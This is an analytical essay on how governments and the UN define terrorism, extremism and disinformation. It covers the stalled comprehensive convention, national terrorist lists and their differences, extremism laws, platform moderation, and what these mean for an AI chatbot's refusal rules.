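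If the group bombed a civilian bus instead, the bombers would be war criminals. But the Islamic Conference's text would exempt them from the terrorism convention, because the exemption covers activities that the law of war governs, including those that law forbids. The coordinator's text would do the same for any group that counted as armed forces. Neither text approves of the bombing, and a court could punish it severely under other law. But it would be awkward for a convention against terrorism to exempt such a bombing, and the Islamic Conference's broader wording would do so more often.

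Finally, suppose a state's soldiers, outside any armed conflict, shoot unarmed villagers to frighten their neighbors into leaving. The coordinator's text exempts the soldiers if other international rules, such as human rights law, govern what they did. The Islamic Conference's text does not exempt them, because they broke those rules. Overall, the coordinator's text sets conditions for exempting rebels but exempts even soldiers who break the rules, while the Islamic Conference's text exempts rebels readily and, outside armed conflict, exempts soldiers only if they follow the rules.

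### The 2007 compromise

By 2007 Maria Telalian, a Greek diplomat, was coordinating the talks. The package she presented kept both disputed paragraphs of the 2002 coordinator's text word for word and added assurances. One addition stated that acts matching the definition in article 2 "remain punishable" under other laws even when the convention did not apply. A new paragraph stated that the convention did not affect the law of war, in particular its rules on lawful acts. A new passage in the preamble repeated that an exemption did not condone unlawful acts. Article 18 later became article 3, next to the definition.

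Telalian's best argument was that states had accepted most of this before. In 2013 she took delegations through the package paragraph by paragraph and showed that much of the wording came from the treaties on terrorist bombings and nuclear terrorism. Both already contained the exemption for "armed forces". One possible reason governments accepted it there but not in a general convention is that the earlier treaties only regulate certain methods, whereas a general convention would define the word "terrorism", and governments would use that definition in every later argument about who is a terrorist.

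For the truck bombing, the package helps an organized resistance force more than it helps the cousins. The new paragraph mentions acts that are "lawful" under the law of war, and fighters with combatant status can claim a right to attack enemy soldiers. The law of war may not forbid the cousins to attack the truck, but it doesn't give them a right to do so. A 2005 proposal to protect acts that are "not unlawful" under that law might have covered them. The shooting of the villagers also stays outside the convention. Under the package, the soldiers remain punishable under other laws, but there is no guarantee that their own government will prosecute them.

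Six years of talks on the package produced no agreement. At the committee's session in April 2013, several delegations called it a delicately balanced text and wanted no further changes. Some of its supporters argued that any amendment would upset the balance between the two 2002 versions. Other delegations refused to treat it as a "take it or leave it" offer. Some still preferred the Islamic Conference's text but were willing to keep discussing the compromise. Several wanted the convention itself to distinguish terrorism from the struggle of peoples under occupation.

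Telalian had tried to meet some of these objections in 2011 with a draft resolution for the Assembly to adopt alongside the convention. It reaffirmed that every state must refrain from organizing or assisting terrorist acts in another state. Critics answered that substantive legal questions did not belong in an accompanying resolution. The version the committee printed in 2013 also gave the treaty a new title without the word "comprehensive". This change may have been prudent, since some participants had questioned the usefulness of a comprehensive convention that did not cover all terrorist acts.

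Procedure made agreement harder. The negotiators treated nothing as agreed until everything was agreed, and several delegations wanted the Assembly to adopt the convention by consensus. Others noted that it had just adopted the Arms Trade Treaty without consensus. A vote might have produced a convention, but a treaty binds only the states that join it. If other states had outvoted the Islamic bloc, the convention might have failed to attract many of the countries whose cooperation on extradition its supporters wanted.

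The committee recommended handing the work to a working group of the Sixth Committee, the Assembly's legal committee, and has not met since. In 2024 the working group was to finalize the convention and discuss a proposed high-level conference on terrorism, as its chair explained in the United Nations' *Measures to eliminate international terrorism* (2024). In 2025 it had the same task and met on October 17 and November 6. According to the United Nations' *Summaries of meetings*, the Sixth Committee took note of the chair's oral report on November 14 and adopted a resolution without a vote a week later. The resolution recommended setting up another working group in 2026 and encouraged member states to redouble their efforts in the meantime, as the previous year's resolution had.

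In the debate that autumn, some speakers said nothing justified postponing the negotiations indefinitely. Others thought it might be premature to call a conference to negotiate a treaty while states still disagreed on key concepts.

### Do states at least agree on the act?

There is good evidence that governments' disagreement over terrorism is mainly, though perhaps not only, about exemptions. Article 2 stayed the same from 2002 to 2013, while article 18 went through several versions. In his 2002 report, Rowe told the committee that article 18 was the key issue and that the other outstanding matters could be resolved if it were settled. In 2013, Telalian said the outstanding issues revolved "primarily" around the exemptions.

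Some governments have tried to change article 2 itself. In 2005 Cuba proposed that it also cover anyone in a position to control a state's troops who, in a way incompatible with international law, orders, permits or actively takes part in planning one of the offenses. Nicaragua later proposed a similar paragraph for people who control armed groups that answer to a state but don't belong to its armed forces. Both proposals left the list of harms and the required purpose unchanged, but they would have addressed who could commit the crime in article 2 instead of leaving that to the exclusion clause.

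Opponents replied that the convention was meant to deal with individual criminal responsibility, which was incompatible with the idea of state terrorism, and that other bodies of law already covered state military action. The first objection is weaker than it looks, because Cuba's paragraph would have made individual commanders criminally liable. The second is stronger. A general who orders the bombing of a market can already face charges for war crimes, and it is not obvious what a terrorism charge would add except the name. But the name was probably much of the purpose for Cuba's side, since a convention without Cuba's paragraph would let governments call rebels terrorists while their own commanders could be called war criminals at worst.

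The agreement on harms may also be less firm than it looks. Article 2 includes property damage that causes major economic loss, even if nobody is hurt. That could cover activists who disabled an oil pipeline to force a change in climate policy, or strikers who wrecked a port's cranes during a dispute with the government. Some states would prosecute them as terrorists and others as vandals. Negotiators have had little reason to argue over such cases while the dispute over article 18 blocks the whole convention, so their silence is poor evidence of agreement. The view that states disagree about which people the definition should cover, and not which acts, holds up well for deliberate killing but is largely untested for property damage.

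### Saul's narrower definition

In January 2026, Ben Saul, the UN's special rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism, published a model definition of terrorism that binds no government. Saul is a law professor at the University of Sydney and, as rapporteur, an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council. *When Fighting Terror Threatens Human Rights* (Fuhrer, 2026) describes the proposal and the debate on it. It was written for Geneva International Centre for Justice, an advocacy group that supports Saul's call for a narrow definition.

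Saul mainly worries that vague laws let governments treat journalists, opponents and human rights defenders as terrorists. He therefore defines the core act much more narrowly than article 2 does. It covers intentionally killing people, causing them serious bodily injury or taking them hostage, but not causing mental harm. Damage to property counts only when it is a direct means of killing or injuring people, so the pipeline activists would not be terrorists. The offender must intend to provoke a state of terror in the public or to unduly compel a government or an international organization. The offender must also intend to advance a political or ideological purpose, which would exclude the extortionist who poisoned the water for a ransom. Saul would not list religious motives, because he thinks targeting them does more to stigmatize believers than to condemn the crime.

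The exclusion clause protects impartial humanitarian work, protest that does not cause death, and conduct in armed conflict that complies with the law of war. The last exemption offers a way around the dispute over "armed forces" and "parties". For the truck bombing, Saul would ask whether the attack complied with the law of war, whoever carried it out. The bombers would have a strong claim to the exemption if they chose a military target and took care to spare civilians, but none if they bombed the bus to terrify its passengers' community. This test is fairer than either 2002 text and better matches most people's intuitions about the two attacks.

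It would probably not satisfy the governments that have opposed the Islamic Conference's wording, though, because a test based on compliance can apply to a state's own soldiers as well as to rebels. Saul acknowledged this in March 2026, when Ukraine raised Russian attacks on civilian infrastructure and he replied that deliberately targeting it to spread terror among civilians is a war crime and, under certain conditions, could also amount to terrorism.

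The Human Rights Council debated the report on March 10 and 11. According to Fuhrer, delegations broadly agreed that the world urgently needs a precise definition. The OIC shared that aim but insisted, as it had in 2002, that the definition exclude the legitimate struggle of people under occupation. Algeria recalled that others had once labelled its liberation movement terrorist. The European Union shared Saul's worry about vague laws and added that its own definition already respected human rights.

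Other governments used Saul's definition against their opponents. Ukraine said that Russia's conduct contained its elements, and Iran said the same of attacks on its own territory, including one on a school in Minab and the killing of its Supreme Leader. The representative of Palestine asked Saul to take account of occupation when analyzing terrorism, and described Israeli settlement activity as a source of terror for civilians. A government can sincerely want a precise definition and still expect it to cover its enemies' conduct. Some of these claims may well be right, since Saul told the Council that certain acts of settler violence could qualify. But the debate gives little reason to think that these governments would accept the same test for their own forces and allies.

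Several civil society groups agreed that vague definitions help governments abuse the law. But they argued that counterterrorism powers are designed to avoid due process, and that governments would keep misusing them under any definition.

### The vote of July 2026

On July 1, 2026, the General Assembly voted on the ninth review of its Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy, a framework for cooperation that it adopted by consensus in 2006 and usually reviews every two years. Every earlier review had passed by consensus. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Text Affirming UN Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy* reports 140 votes in favor, 3 against and 1 abstention. Japan's delegate later said that the abstention was a technical error and that Japan had meant to vote in favor.

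The strategy contains no agreed definition of terrorism, so this was not a vote on one. The resolution only called on states to make every effort to conclude the convention, which governments with opposite views on article 18 can all support. The three countries that voted no also gave other reasons. The United States, which had asked for the vote, called the text "bloated" and outdated, and objected to references to sustainable development goals, gender and diversity programs. Israel considered the text outdated, long and repetitive. Argentina said it wanted to draw attention to the importance of reviewing the strategy.

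Most of the other complaints were not about the definition either. The OIC had proposed that the text condemn racist and right-wing extremist violence against Muslims, and regretted that it did not. *What's Next After UN Counterterrorism Review Failed to Deliver Reform* (Kimari, Alexion and Homstad, 2026) criticized the review for leaving human rights protections weak and the UN's large counterterrorism system unchecked. So the vote shows that consensus on terrorism has become harder to reach at the UN, but it gives almost no indication of how many states would accept a particular version of article 18.

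In its speech, Mexico complained of persistent "legal vagueness and fragmentation" and called for a general convention with an agreed definition. India's ambassador, Parvathaneni Harish, demanded the same convention and rejected any search for a grievance that might justify terrorism, according to the Greek Herald's *India demands political will for CCIT adoption at UN*. Prokerala's *UNGA again urges adoption of terrorism convention proposed by India* reported that he also said the fight against terrorism could succeed only if states stopped distinguishing between good and bad terrorists.

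The OIC could accept much of that, because it does not regard people who resist an occupation as terrorists. It thinks the exemption distinguishes resistance from terrorism, while its opponents think the exemption excuses terrorism. Neither side is asking for permission to commit terrorism, which is partly why appeals to political will have achieved so little.

Governments also continued to accuse each other. Ukraine described Russia's invasion as a campaign of terror against civilians, and Russia replied that Ukraine was the one attacking civilians. In the United Nations transcript, Iran calls the strikes on its nuclear facilities "tantamount to an act of nuclear terrorism". Under the 2007 package, such strikes would not be terrorism if a state's armed forces carried them out during an armed conflict, even if they were unlawful. Iran would need something like Cuba's amendment to make the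 accusation under the convention.

### The autumn session of 2026

The Sixth Committee returned to the subject from October 5 to 7, 2026, with instructions to set up another working group. China's deputy ambassador, Sun Lei, supported a comprehensive convention and opposed double standards, political uses of counterterrorism and its use as a pretext for interfering in other countries. Xinhua's *中国代表：中方反对将反恐政治化工具化* (2026), a Chinese-language report of the speech, adds that Sun asked the UN to put the Balochistan Liberation Army, a separatist group that fights Pakistan, on its sanctions list soon. For a state like China, the convention and the listing of particular groups evidently go together. An OIC member might support the same convention hoping it would keep some other group off such lists.

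*Measures to eliminate international terrorism*, the United Nations' page for the 2026 session, recorded the October debate but no result as of November 6. Another one-year extension is most likely, given what the committee did in 2024 and 2025.

States are also preparing a separate treaty on crimes against humanity, and in October India argued that it should cover terrorism, as reported in IANS's *Terrorism should be considered crimes against humanity* (2026). That would have some advantages, because the established concept of a crime against humanity requires a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. A massacre of civilians could qualify whether or not its perpetrators were fighting an occupation, while the attack on the army truck would normally fall outside. But many attacks that governments call terrorism are isolated and would not meet that threshold. If negotiators covered them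 by adding terrorism as a separate crime, they would have to define it, and the argument over article 18 could resume in the new treaty's negotiations.

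## Which groups and ideas do states label terrorist or extremist?

While diplomats argued over the treaty, governments kept naming terrorists one at a time. Security Council resolution 1373, adopted in September 2001, required every state to freeze terrorists' money but left each state to decide who the terrorists were. The Council of the EU's *Sanctions against terrorism* explains that the EU drew up its designation list to carry out that resolution. Many other governments keep their own lists.

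With such a list, a labeller could settle the separatist leader's case quickly by looking up his movement, but someone must first choose which list to use. The major lists have little in common beyond al-Qaida and the Islamic State.

### Four groups on seven lists

Hamas is the Palestinian movement that led the attack on Israel of October 7, 2023. Hezbollah is a Lebanese political party with its own army. The Kurdistan Workers' Party, or PKK, fought the Turkish state for four decades, and the Taliban have governed Afghanistan since 2021. All four have killed civilians for political ends, so doubt about whether they did so doesn't explain why states' terrorist lists differ.

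| List | Hamas | Hezbollah | PKK | Taliban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (July 2026) | Yes, since 1997 | Yes, since 1997 | Yes, since 1997 | On a sanctions list only |
| European Union (February 2026) | Yes | Military wing only, since 2013 | Yes | No |
| United Kingdom | Yes; whole movement since 2021 | Yes; whole movement since 2019 | Yes, since 2001 | No |
| Russia | No | No | No | Ban suspended in April 2025 |
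| Türkiye | No | No | Yes | No |
| China | No | No | No | No |
| UN Security Council | No | No | No | Sanctions on leaders and associates |

The United States has two main lists. The State Department names Foreign Terrorist Organizations (FTOs), and knowingly helping one of them is a serious crime. The Congressional Research Service's *The Foreign Terrorist Organization (FTO) List* (2025) dates the entries for Hamas, Hezbollah and the PKK to October 8, 1997. The second list, Specially Designated Global Terrorists, is mainly used to freeze property. The Taliban are only on the second list. A US Department of Defense report (2026) said in February that the State Department was considering adding them to the first, but the National Counterterrorism Center's *FTO Logos and Emblems, as of July 2026* (2026) still omits them. It includes the Haqqani Network, though, whose leader became the Taliban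 government's interior minister in 2021.

The EU lists all of Hamas as a terrorist group but only the military wing of Hezbollah, although Hezbollah's leaders have denied that its wings are separate. The United States and Britain list all of Hezbollah. The group has long held seats in Lebanon's parliament, so a campaign speech for one of its candidates would promote a terrorist group under the American and British lists, but arguably an ordinary party under the EU's.

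Under the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2026/455* (2026), member governments can add a group to the EU's terrorist list only after a court or similar authority has acted against it, for example by opening a terrorism investigation. Adding or removing a group requires a unanimous vote, so any one government can block either. The governments must review every entry at least every six months.

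Russia, China and Türkiye mostly list groups that threaten them. China published its list in three batches between 2003 and 2012, and Beijing links every name on it to independence for the Uyghurs of Xinjiang. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye called Hamas a liberation group in October 2023. Western governments are selective too. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Submission to the United Nations Special Rapporteur on Counterterrorism and Human Rights* (2025) argues that anti-Palestinian agendas shaped American terrorism law well before 2001.

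The Western lists nevertheless overlap considerably. The United States, the EU and the United Kingdom all name Hamas, the PKK and even the Tamil Tigers, whom Sri Lanka's army defeated in 2009. A joint project limited to Western allies would start from that overlap but still have differences to settle. The EU lists The Base, a neo-Nazi network founded by an American, while the US list covers only foreign organizations and omits it. The US list includes the German group Antifa Ost and the Lebanese and Sudanese branches of the Muslim Brotherhood, none of which the EU lists.

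The United States and the EU both list Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps as a terrorist organization. The EU added it in February 2026. The coordinator's text of the draft UN convention would exempt much of what the Guards do because they are part of a state's armed forces.

### What does a listing forbid?

Governments designed their terrorist lists for banks, border guards and prosecutors, and most of the lists do not directly regulate speech. The EU's list freezes a group's funds and bars others from giving it money, but it does not cover praise for the group. Whether someone in an EU country can legally honor a dead PKK commander depends on that country's criminal law.

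British law goes much further, making it an offense to invite support for a banned organization, or to express a supportive opinion while being reckless about whether the audience will start supporting it. Displaying a flag or placard can also be a crime. A eulogy for a PKK commander would therefore be legally risky in London.

American law permits the eulogy if the speaker acts independently, but it can forbid advice that most people would consider benign. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), activists wanted to teach PKK members to use international law to resolve disputes peacefully and to petition the United Nations. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that Congress could make this a crime, because expert help of any kind frees up a group's resources and lends it legitimacy.

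The US and the UK agree that the PKK is a terrorist organization, but their laws would lead a model to refuse different requests. A model that followed American law would write a PKK eulogy for an admirer acting independently of the group, but would decline to coach a PKK member on petitioning the UN. One that followed British law would have to be far more careful with the eulogy. Even if the members of a joint project shared a list of terrorist groups, they would also need to agree on what the model may do for those groups or say about them.

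### From drug cartels to Palestine Action

In February 2025 the United States designated eight Latin American cartels and gangs as Foreign Terrorist Organizations. President Trump's stated reason was that such groups threaten Americans' safety, national security and stability in the region (Rubio 2025, *Terrorist Designations Of International Cartels*). The label had previously been for groups that use violence for political ends (Verza 2026, *Trump list of US-designated 'foreign terrorist organizations' in Latin America*). By Verza's count, the US list included 22 criminal groups from Latin America and the Caribbean by November 13, 2026. Guatemala and Argentina have taken similar steps against some groups.

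The statute's definition does not fit cartel violence neatly. One part excludes the use of guns and explosives "for mere personal monetary gain", though the government can rely on other parts, such as those on kidnapping and assassination. The draft UN convention would cover cartel violence more easily, while Saul's model definition would exclude most of it for lack of a political purpose.

The change could affect far more requests than one would expect from the number of groups. Many narcocorridos, which are Mexican ballads about drug traffickers, praise their subjects. Several Mexican states restrict public performances because the songs glorify crime. A chatbot that uses the American list and is barred from glorifying terrorism would have to treat a request for a ballad praising a Sinaloa Cartel boss like a request for a hymn to the Islamic State.

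The British government added Palestine Action to its list of banned terrorist groups in July 2025. The group targets companies it links to Israel's military, mainly the arms maker Elbit Systems, and some of its members had just broken into an air force base and sprayed paint on two planes. The UK government's *Proscribed terrorist groups or organisations* (2025) explains that terrorism in British law includes serious property damage, even if nobody is hurt, when it is done for a political or similar cause and to influence a government or intimidate the public.

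Huda Ammori, a co-founder of Palestine Action, challenged the UK's ban on the group. The High Court ruled in February 2026 that the ban was unlawful, partly because it restricted free speech and assembly disproportionately, but the Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in June. According to the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary Huda Ammori v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), the group was responsible for three terrorist incidents, all involving serious damage to business premises, and its activities were becoming more serious. The court also said the group worked through covert cells and presented a real risk of injury to the public. The judges thought the Home Secretary was better placed than a court to assess future threats. They accepted that the ban would have a "chilling effect" on people who feared that supporting Palestinians might look like supporting the group, but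 considered this proportionate.

Ammori then appealed to the Supreme Court, which heard the case on November 4 and 5 and reserved its judgment. The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026) reports her lawyers' argument that only three of the group's 385 actions over five years met the legal definition of terrorism. The proportion is a weak argument by itself, because it would be the same for a group that bombed three trains and held 382 peaceful meetings. Her case depends more on the kind of act, since many people would call three attacks on factories sabotage but three attacks on trains terrorism.

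Alkarama, a human rights group that focuses on the Arab world, has proposed limiting the definition of terrorism to killing and serious bodily injury, and calling an organization terrorist only if such acts are among its primary purposes or activities. British Jewish organizations disagreed in court about whether an activist group targeted Jews. Two said that activists had attacked Jewish charities and businesses, while another called the claim that the group targeted Jews a "fundamental fallacy".

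The case also bears on which acts count as terrorism, because British judges disagreed about a ban based on damage to property. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *State Department advances Trump crackdown on ‘far-left terrorism’* (2026) reports that the UN's human rights chief had already warned that Britain was applying terrorism law to conduct "not terrorist in nature". The United States took Britain's side on August 26, when it sanctioned Palestine Action and two other groups. JURIST's *US Treasury sanctions Palestine Action, two other groups over alleged terrorism ties* (2026) notes that these sanctions fall under a property-freezing category that is legally distinct from the Foreign Terrorist Organization list.

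British police have arrested more than 3,000 people since the ban on Palestine Action, and Euronews' *UK Supreme Court to hear appeal against ban on Palestine Action group* (2026) reported that the ban had failed to quell support for the group. In June 2025, a chatbot could have written a placard supporting Palestine Action for a British user without raising any issue under terrorism law, but a month later someone holding that placard could be arrested.

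### When governments take names off

Russia put the Taliban on its terrorist list in 2003. In December 2024 its parliament changed the law so that a court could suspend a ban. The Supreme Court first used the new provision the following April, when it suspended the Taliban ban in a closed hearing (TASS, *Russia suspends Taliban ban following court ruling*). According to the Russian Prosecutor General's Office's *The ban on the activities of the Taliban movement has been suspended* (2025), a court can suspend a ban only if the group has stopped promoting, justifying and supporting terrorism, or committing terrorist crimes "against the interests of Russia".

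Under those last words, a group could presumably qualify while still attacking someone else. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Press release on suspending the terrorist status of the Taliban movement* (2025) was fairly open about the motives. It said the decision cleared the way for a full partnership with Kabul, praised the Taliban's operations against the Islamic State's Afghan branch, and cited the prospect of trade and energy projects. Russia recognized the Taliban government less than three months later.

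American law leaves similar room for foreign policy. The Secretary of State can revoke a designation if the circumstances behind it have changed or if national security warrants it. Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, a rebel group that grew out of al-Qaida's Syrian branch, overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and its leader became Syria's president. The United States removed the group from the Foreign Terrorist Organization list in July 2025 and from the last US terrorism list it was still on in August 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Rescinds Syria’s State Sponsor of Terrorism Designation* (2026). Britain lifted its own ban in October 2025, which left 83 banned organizations, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *UK removes Hayat Tahrir al-Sham from terrorist organisation list*. Hamas had also asked Britain to lift its ban, but the Home Office refused,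 according to Middle East Eye's *UK Home Office rejects Hamas application to overturn terror list ban*.

The reversals were defensible, since diplomats could hardly treat a country's president as an outlaw while negotiating with him, but they create a practical problem for AI developers. A model trained in early 2025 to treat HTS as a terrorist group might still refuse to draft friendly letters to Syria's new rulers after Washington had begun sending them. A developer could fix this by having the model look up the current list, but the model's treatment of a group would then change whenever whoever maintains the list added or removed that group.

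The PKK may be the next group whose terrorist listing divides states. It announced in May 2025 that it would dissolve, and in August 2026 Türkiye's parliament passed a law on its disbandment that includes a limited amnesty. The National's *Turkey passes law to dissolve PKK militant group* (2026) reported that the fate of the group's jailed founder, Abdullah Öcalan, remained unclear. The law took effect on August 18, and a ministerial board supervises the process, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye forms four panels to oversee PKK disarmament* (2026). On December 4, Euronews' Arabic service reported that Türkiye was beginning practical steps to disarm the group. Türkiye, the United States and the EU all still listed the PKK when the law passed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Ankara establishes framework to disband Kurdistan Workers' Party*. If Türkiye eventually dropped its designation,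 the EU could keep its own until every member state agreed to remove it.

### Türkiye, Sweden and who belongs to the PKK

States can agree that a group is terrorist and still disagree about who belongs to it. Sweden had called the PKK terrorist since 1984, earlier than the United States or the EU. But when Sweden applied to join NATO in May 2022, which required every member's consent, Türkiye objected that Sweden sheltered terrorists.

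Much of the dispute concerned two other groups. The first was the YPG, a Kurdish militia in Syria that Türkiye regards as part of the PKK. The United States had armed it to fight the Islamic State, and Swedish politicians had met its political representatives. The second was the movement of the preacher Fethullah Gülen, whom Türkiye blames for the attempted coup of 2016. Türkiye calls it the Fethullahist Terrorist Organization, or FETÖ. Neither group was on the EU's list.

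In June 2022 Türkiye signed a memorandum with Sweden and Finland, which had applied together to join NATO. The two applicants confirmed that the PKK was a terrorist organization and promised not to support the YPG or "the organisation described as FETÖ in Türkiye". This wording gave Türkiye a commitment about the Gülen movement, which it calls FETÖ, without requiring Sweden or Finland to call the movement terrorist.

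But the signatories still had to apply the memorandum to individual people. Türkiye wanted Sweden to extradite dozens of people, including the journalist Bülent Keneş. In December 2022 Sweden's Supreme Court blocked his extradition, partly because he had refugee status and some of the accusations were political. Sweden changed its constitution and, from June 2023, made participation in a terrorist organization a crime. Türkiye's parliament approved Sweden's NATO membership in January 2024, twenty months after Sweden applied.

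Besides its demands about terrorism, Türkiye wanted American F-16 fighter jets, and the US government approved the sale within days of the vote. So it is hard to say how long the disagreement over definitions alone would have delayed Sweden's entry. If a joint AI project needed every member's consent, members could similarly trade a refusal rule for something else.

### Can there be extremism without violence?

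Terrorist lists name groups that somebody accuses of violence or sabotage, but laws on extremism often apply even when nobody alleges either. The definitions below come from governments with very different political systems, and only the oldest definition always requires violence.

| Text | Operative words | Violence required? | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Convention, 2001 | Seizing or keeping power "through the use of violence", or violent attacks on the constitutional order or public security | Yes | Police cooperation and extradition between members |
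| Shanghai Cooperation Organisation convention, 2017 | Resolving conflicts by "violent and other unconstitutional actions" | No | Similar cooperation, plus duties to pass national laws |
| Russia's 2002 law, as amended | Includes "incitement of social, racial, national or religious discord" | Only for some items | Bans on groups and publications; criminal charges |
| Xinjiang's 2017 regulation | Includes "irregular beards or name selection" that spreads fanaticism | No | "Education", punishment and, in practice, mass detention |
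| United Kingdom, 2024 | Promoting an ideology based on "violence, hatred or intolerance" with certain aims | No | Loss of government funding and contact |

China, Russia and four Central Asian states founded the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security bloc, in 2001. India, Pakistan, Iran and Belarus have since joined. Its first convention committed members to work together against terrorism, separatism and extremism, and defined all three as involving violence. The 2017 convention defines extremism as an ideology as well as a practice, and extends it beyond violence to "other unconstitutional actions", which could include a peaceful but unauthorized referendum on independence.

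Russia's law on extremist activity has also broadened. In 2002 it covered incitement of social discord only if it involved violence or calls for violence, but a 2007 amendment removed that condition. The definition also includes claims that people are superior or inferior because of their religion, which many believers imply when they say that theirs is the true faith. In 2015 a court banned a book containing verses from the Quran, and parliament then exempted the Bible, the Quran, the Tanakh and the Kangyur, a Tibetan Buddhist canon. The exemption did not help the Jehovah's Witnesses, whose national organization the Supreme Court banned as extremist in 2017.

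Russian courts applied the extremist label to the opposition leader Alexei Navalny's organizations in 2021, to Meta's operation of Facebook and Instagram in 2022, and in 2023 to an "international LGBT movement" that has no members, office or leader. Russia also keeps a federal list of more than 5,000 extremist materials. Since September 2025, people can be fined for deliberately searching online for anything on the list, so a chatbot that retrieved a listed text for a Russian user might expose that user to a fine.

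In 2012 the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, examined Russia's extremism law. It found that the law's broad and imprecise definitions gave officials too much discretion and led to arbitrary enforcement. Later uses of the law largely support that finding. The Commission noted that the Shanghai Convention, which Russia had signed, defined extremism as involving violence, and recommended that the Russian law do the same.

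In the late 2000s, neo-Nazi gangs in Russia killed dozens of people a year, many of them migrants from Central Asia and the Caucasus. The authorities argued that they had to act before hatred turned into murder, and that the courts would prevent the law from being applied too broadly. In 2011 the Supreme Court told judges that criticism of officials, parties or religious beliefs was not in itself incitement to hatred. But that guidance did not prevent the later bans, so it is weak evidence that careful interpretation makes a broad definition safe.

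China's government makes a similar case for prevention in Xinjiang. It describes extremism as the ideological basis of terrorism and points to attacks such as the 2014 knife attack at Kunming's railway station, which killed 31 people. The regional regulation lists fifteen signs of "extremification", which range from forcing others to take part in religious activities to wearing a face veil or refusing public radio and television. In 2022 the UN's human rights office found the concepts vague and easily abused, and concluded that the detentions in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity. China rejected the assessment as disinformation.

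Britain defines extremism as promoting an ideology that aims to destroy other people's fundamental rights, to overturn or replace liberal parliamentary democracy, or to create a "permissive environment" for others to do either. The government said that it needed to stop officials from funding or legitimizing extremist groups, and that the definition would not restrict private speech. The definition isn't a law, so nobody can go to prison under it. The archbishops of Canterbury and York still warned that it could threaten free speech and worship, and that Muslims were the most likely to suffer.

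The British definition of extremism has a mild consequence when a minister applies it, because the minister declines a meeting and the group can continue to publish. If a developer copied the definition into a refusal rule, that mildness would be lost, because a chatbot would decline the request just as it would under the Russian or Chinese wording. A monarchist who wanted a pamphlet on replacing elections with royal rule would probably be refused under all three.

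Similar wording came up at the UN in 2026, when some proposals for the review of the counterterrorism strategy would have added non-violent extremism and separatism. States deadlocked and kept the 2023 text, which left both terms out. Saul (2026), in *A House Divided*, welcomed the omission because he considers both concepts ill-defined, but since it resulted from deadlock, it does not show that most governments reject them. Alkarama would go further and keep even "violent extremism" out of binding international law, arguing that such terms target beliefs and that states should rely on clearly defined offenses. A refusal rule based on this approach would name the conduct, such as incitement to violence or recruitment for an armed group, and would not use the word "extremism".

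### How online platforms used the lists

Social media companies have already tried using designation lists to moderate a global service. In October 2021 The Intercept published Facebook's internal list of "dangerous individuals and organizations", which contained more than 4,000 names, including charities, musicians and people long dead. Nearly 1,000 of the terrorism entries came from the American sanctions list. Facebook had therefore been holding users worldwide to a list that largely reflected American foreign policy and that they couldn't read. It had kept the list secret because it feared that banned groups would evade it and that its employees might come to harm.

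Facebook had also decided how to treat rebels who attacked soldiers and generally spared civilians, a question the UN could not settle. It put them in a less restricted tier and let users praise their nonviolent activities. The company could also reverse itself quickly. It had banned praise of Ukraine's Azov Regiment because of the unit's far-right origins, but allowed some praise when Russia invaded in 2022. It took the regiment off the list in January 2023, five months after Russia had declared it a terrorist organization.

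American sanctions also determined how Facebook treated the Taliban after they captured Kabul in August 2021. It continued to ban them, and its subsidiary WhatsApp shut down a helpline that the Taliban had set up for residents to report looting. Twitter was subject to the same sanctions list and the same American law, but it let Taliban spokesmen keep their accounts.

In another case, Instagram removed a picture of Öcalan with a caption inviting discussion of his solitary confinement. In 2017, Facebook had written guidance allowing people to discuss the prison conditions of someone on the list. It lost track of the guidance when it changed its review system in 2018, so moderators worked without this exception for three years. The company noticed only after its Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews its decisions, took up the appeal in 2021.

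Meta, formerly Facebook, has since narrowed its rules. In late 2023 it replaced its ban on "praise" with one on "glorification", and it now allows discussion of elections, peace agreements and human rights. Meta used to remove the Arabic word *shaheed* whenever it referred to somebody on the list. The word is often translated as "martyr", but many Muslims use it for people who die in accidents as well as in battle. Meta told the Board that the word probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase. The Board called the policy disproportionate in March 2024, and that July Meta agreed to remove such posts only if they broke another rule or contained a signal of violence, such as a picture of a weapon. A eulogy that called the separatist leader a martyr would now have a better chance of staying up. Meta did not agree to publish the list.

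Other companies tried to avoid relying on a national list. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, or GIFCT, in 2017. Its members share "hashes", digital fingerprints that let one company recognize an image or video that another has identified. Each member decides for itself whether to remove the material. The forum originally limited the shared database to groups on the UN's sanctions lists, which were the most neutral choice available. The database therefore covered al-Qaida, the Islamic State and the Taliban, but not Hamas, Hezbollah or the PKK.

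In March 2019 a white supremacist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the massacre live on Facebook. The UN lists did not cover him either, since he belonged to no listed group, and the attack exposed the database's limits. The forum responded with an emergency procedure for members to share hashes of attack footage made by a perpetrator or accomplice, whatever the ideology. In 2021 it extended the database to attackers' manifestos and to certain publications and links. These criteria depend on what the material is and how it relates to an attack, so companies can apply many of them without deciding whether a whole movement is terrorist.

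## What counts as disinformation, and who decides?

Governments can list terrorist groups by name, but they cannot list every false statement in advance, so a disinformation law has to describe such statements in general terms and appoint someone to identify them. States differ on how false a statement must be, what its author must have known or intended, what harm it must threaten, and who makes the final decision about whether it is true.

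| Text | How false? | Knowledge or intent | Harm | Who decides what is true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, Article 207.3 (2022) | False information about the armed forces | Knowledge | None for the basic offense | Courts, which rely on official military accounts |
| Singapore, correction order | False or misleading, even in part | None | A minister must think the order is in the public interest | Any minister, then the High Court |
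| Singapore, criminal offense | Same | Knowledge, or reason to believe | Likely harm to listed public interests | Criminal courts |
| China, Article 291-1 | False reports of dangers, epidemics, disasters or police alerts | Fabrication or knowledge | Serious disruption of social order | Police and courts |
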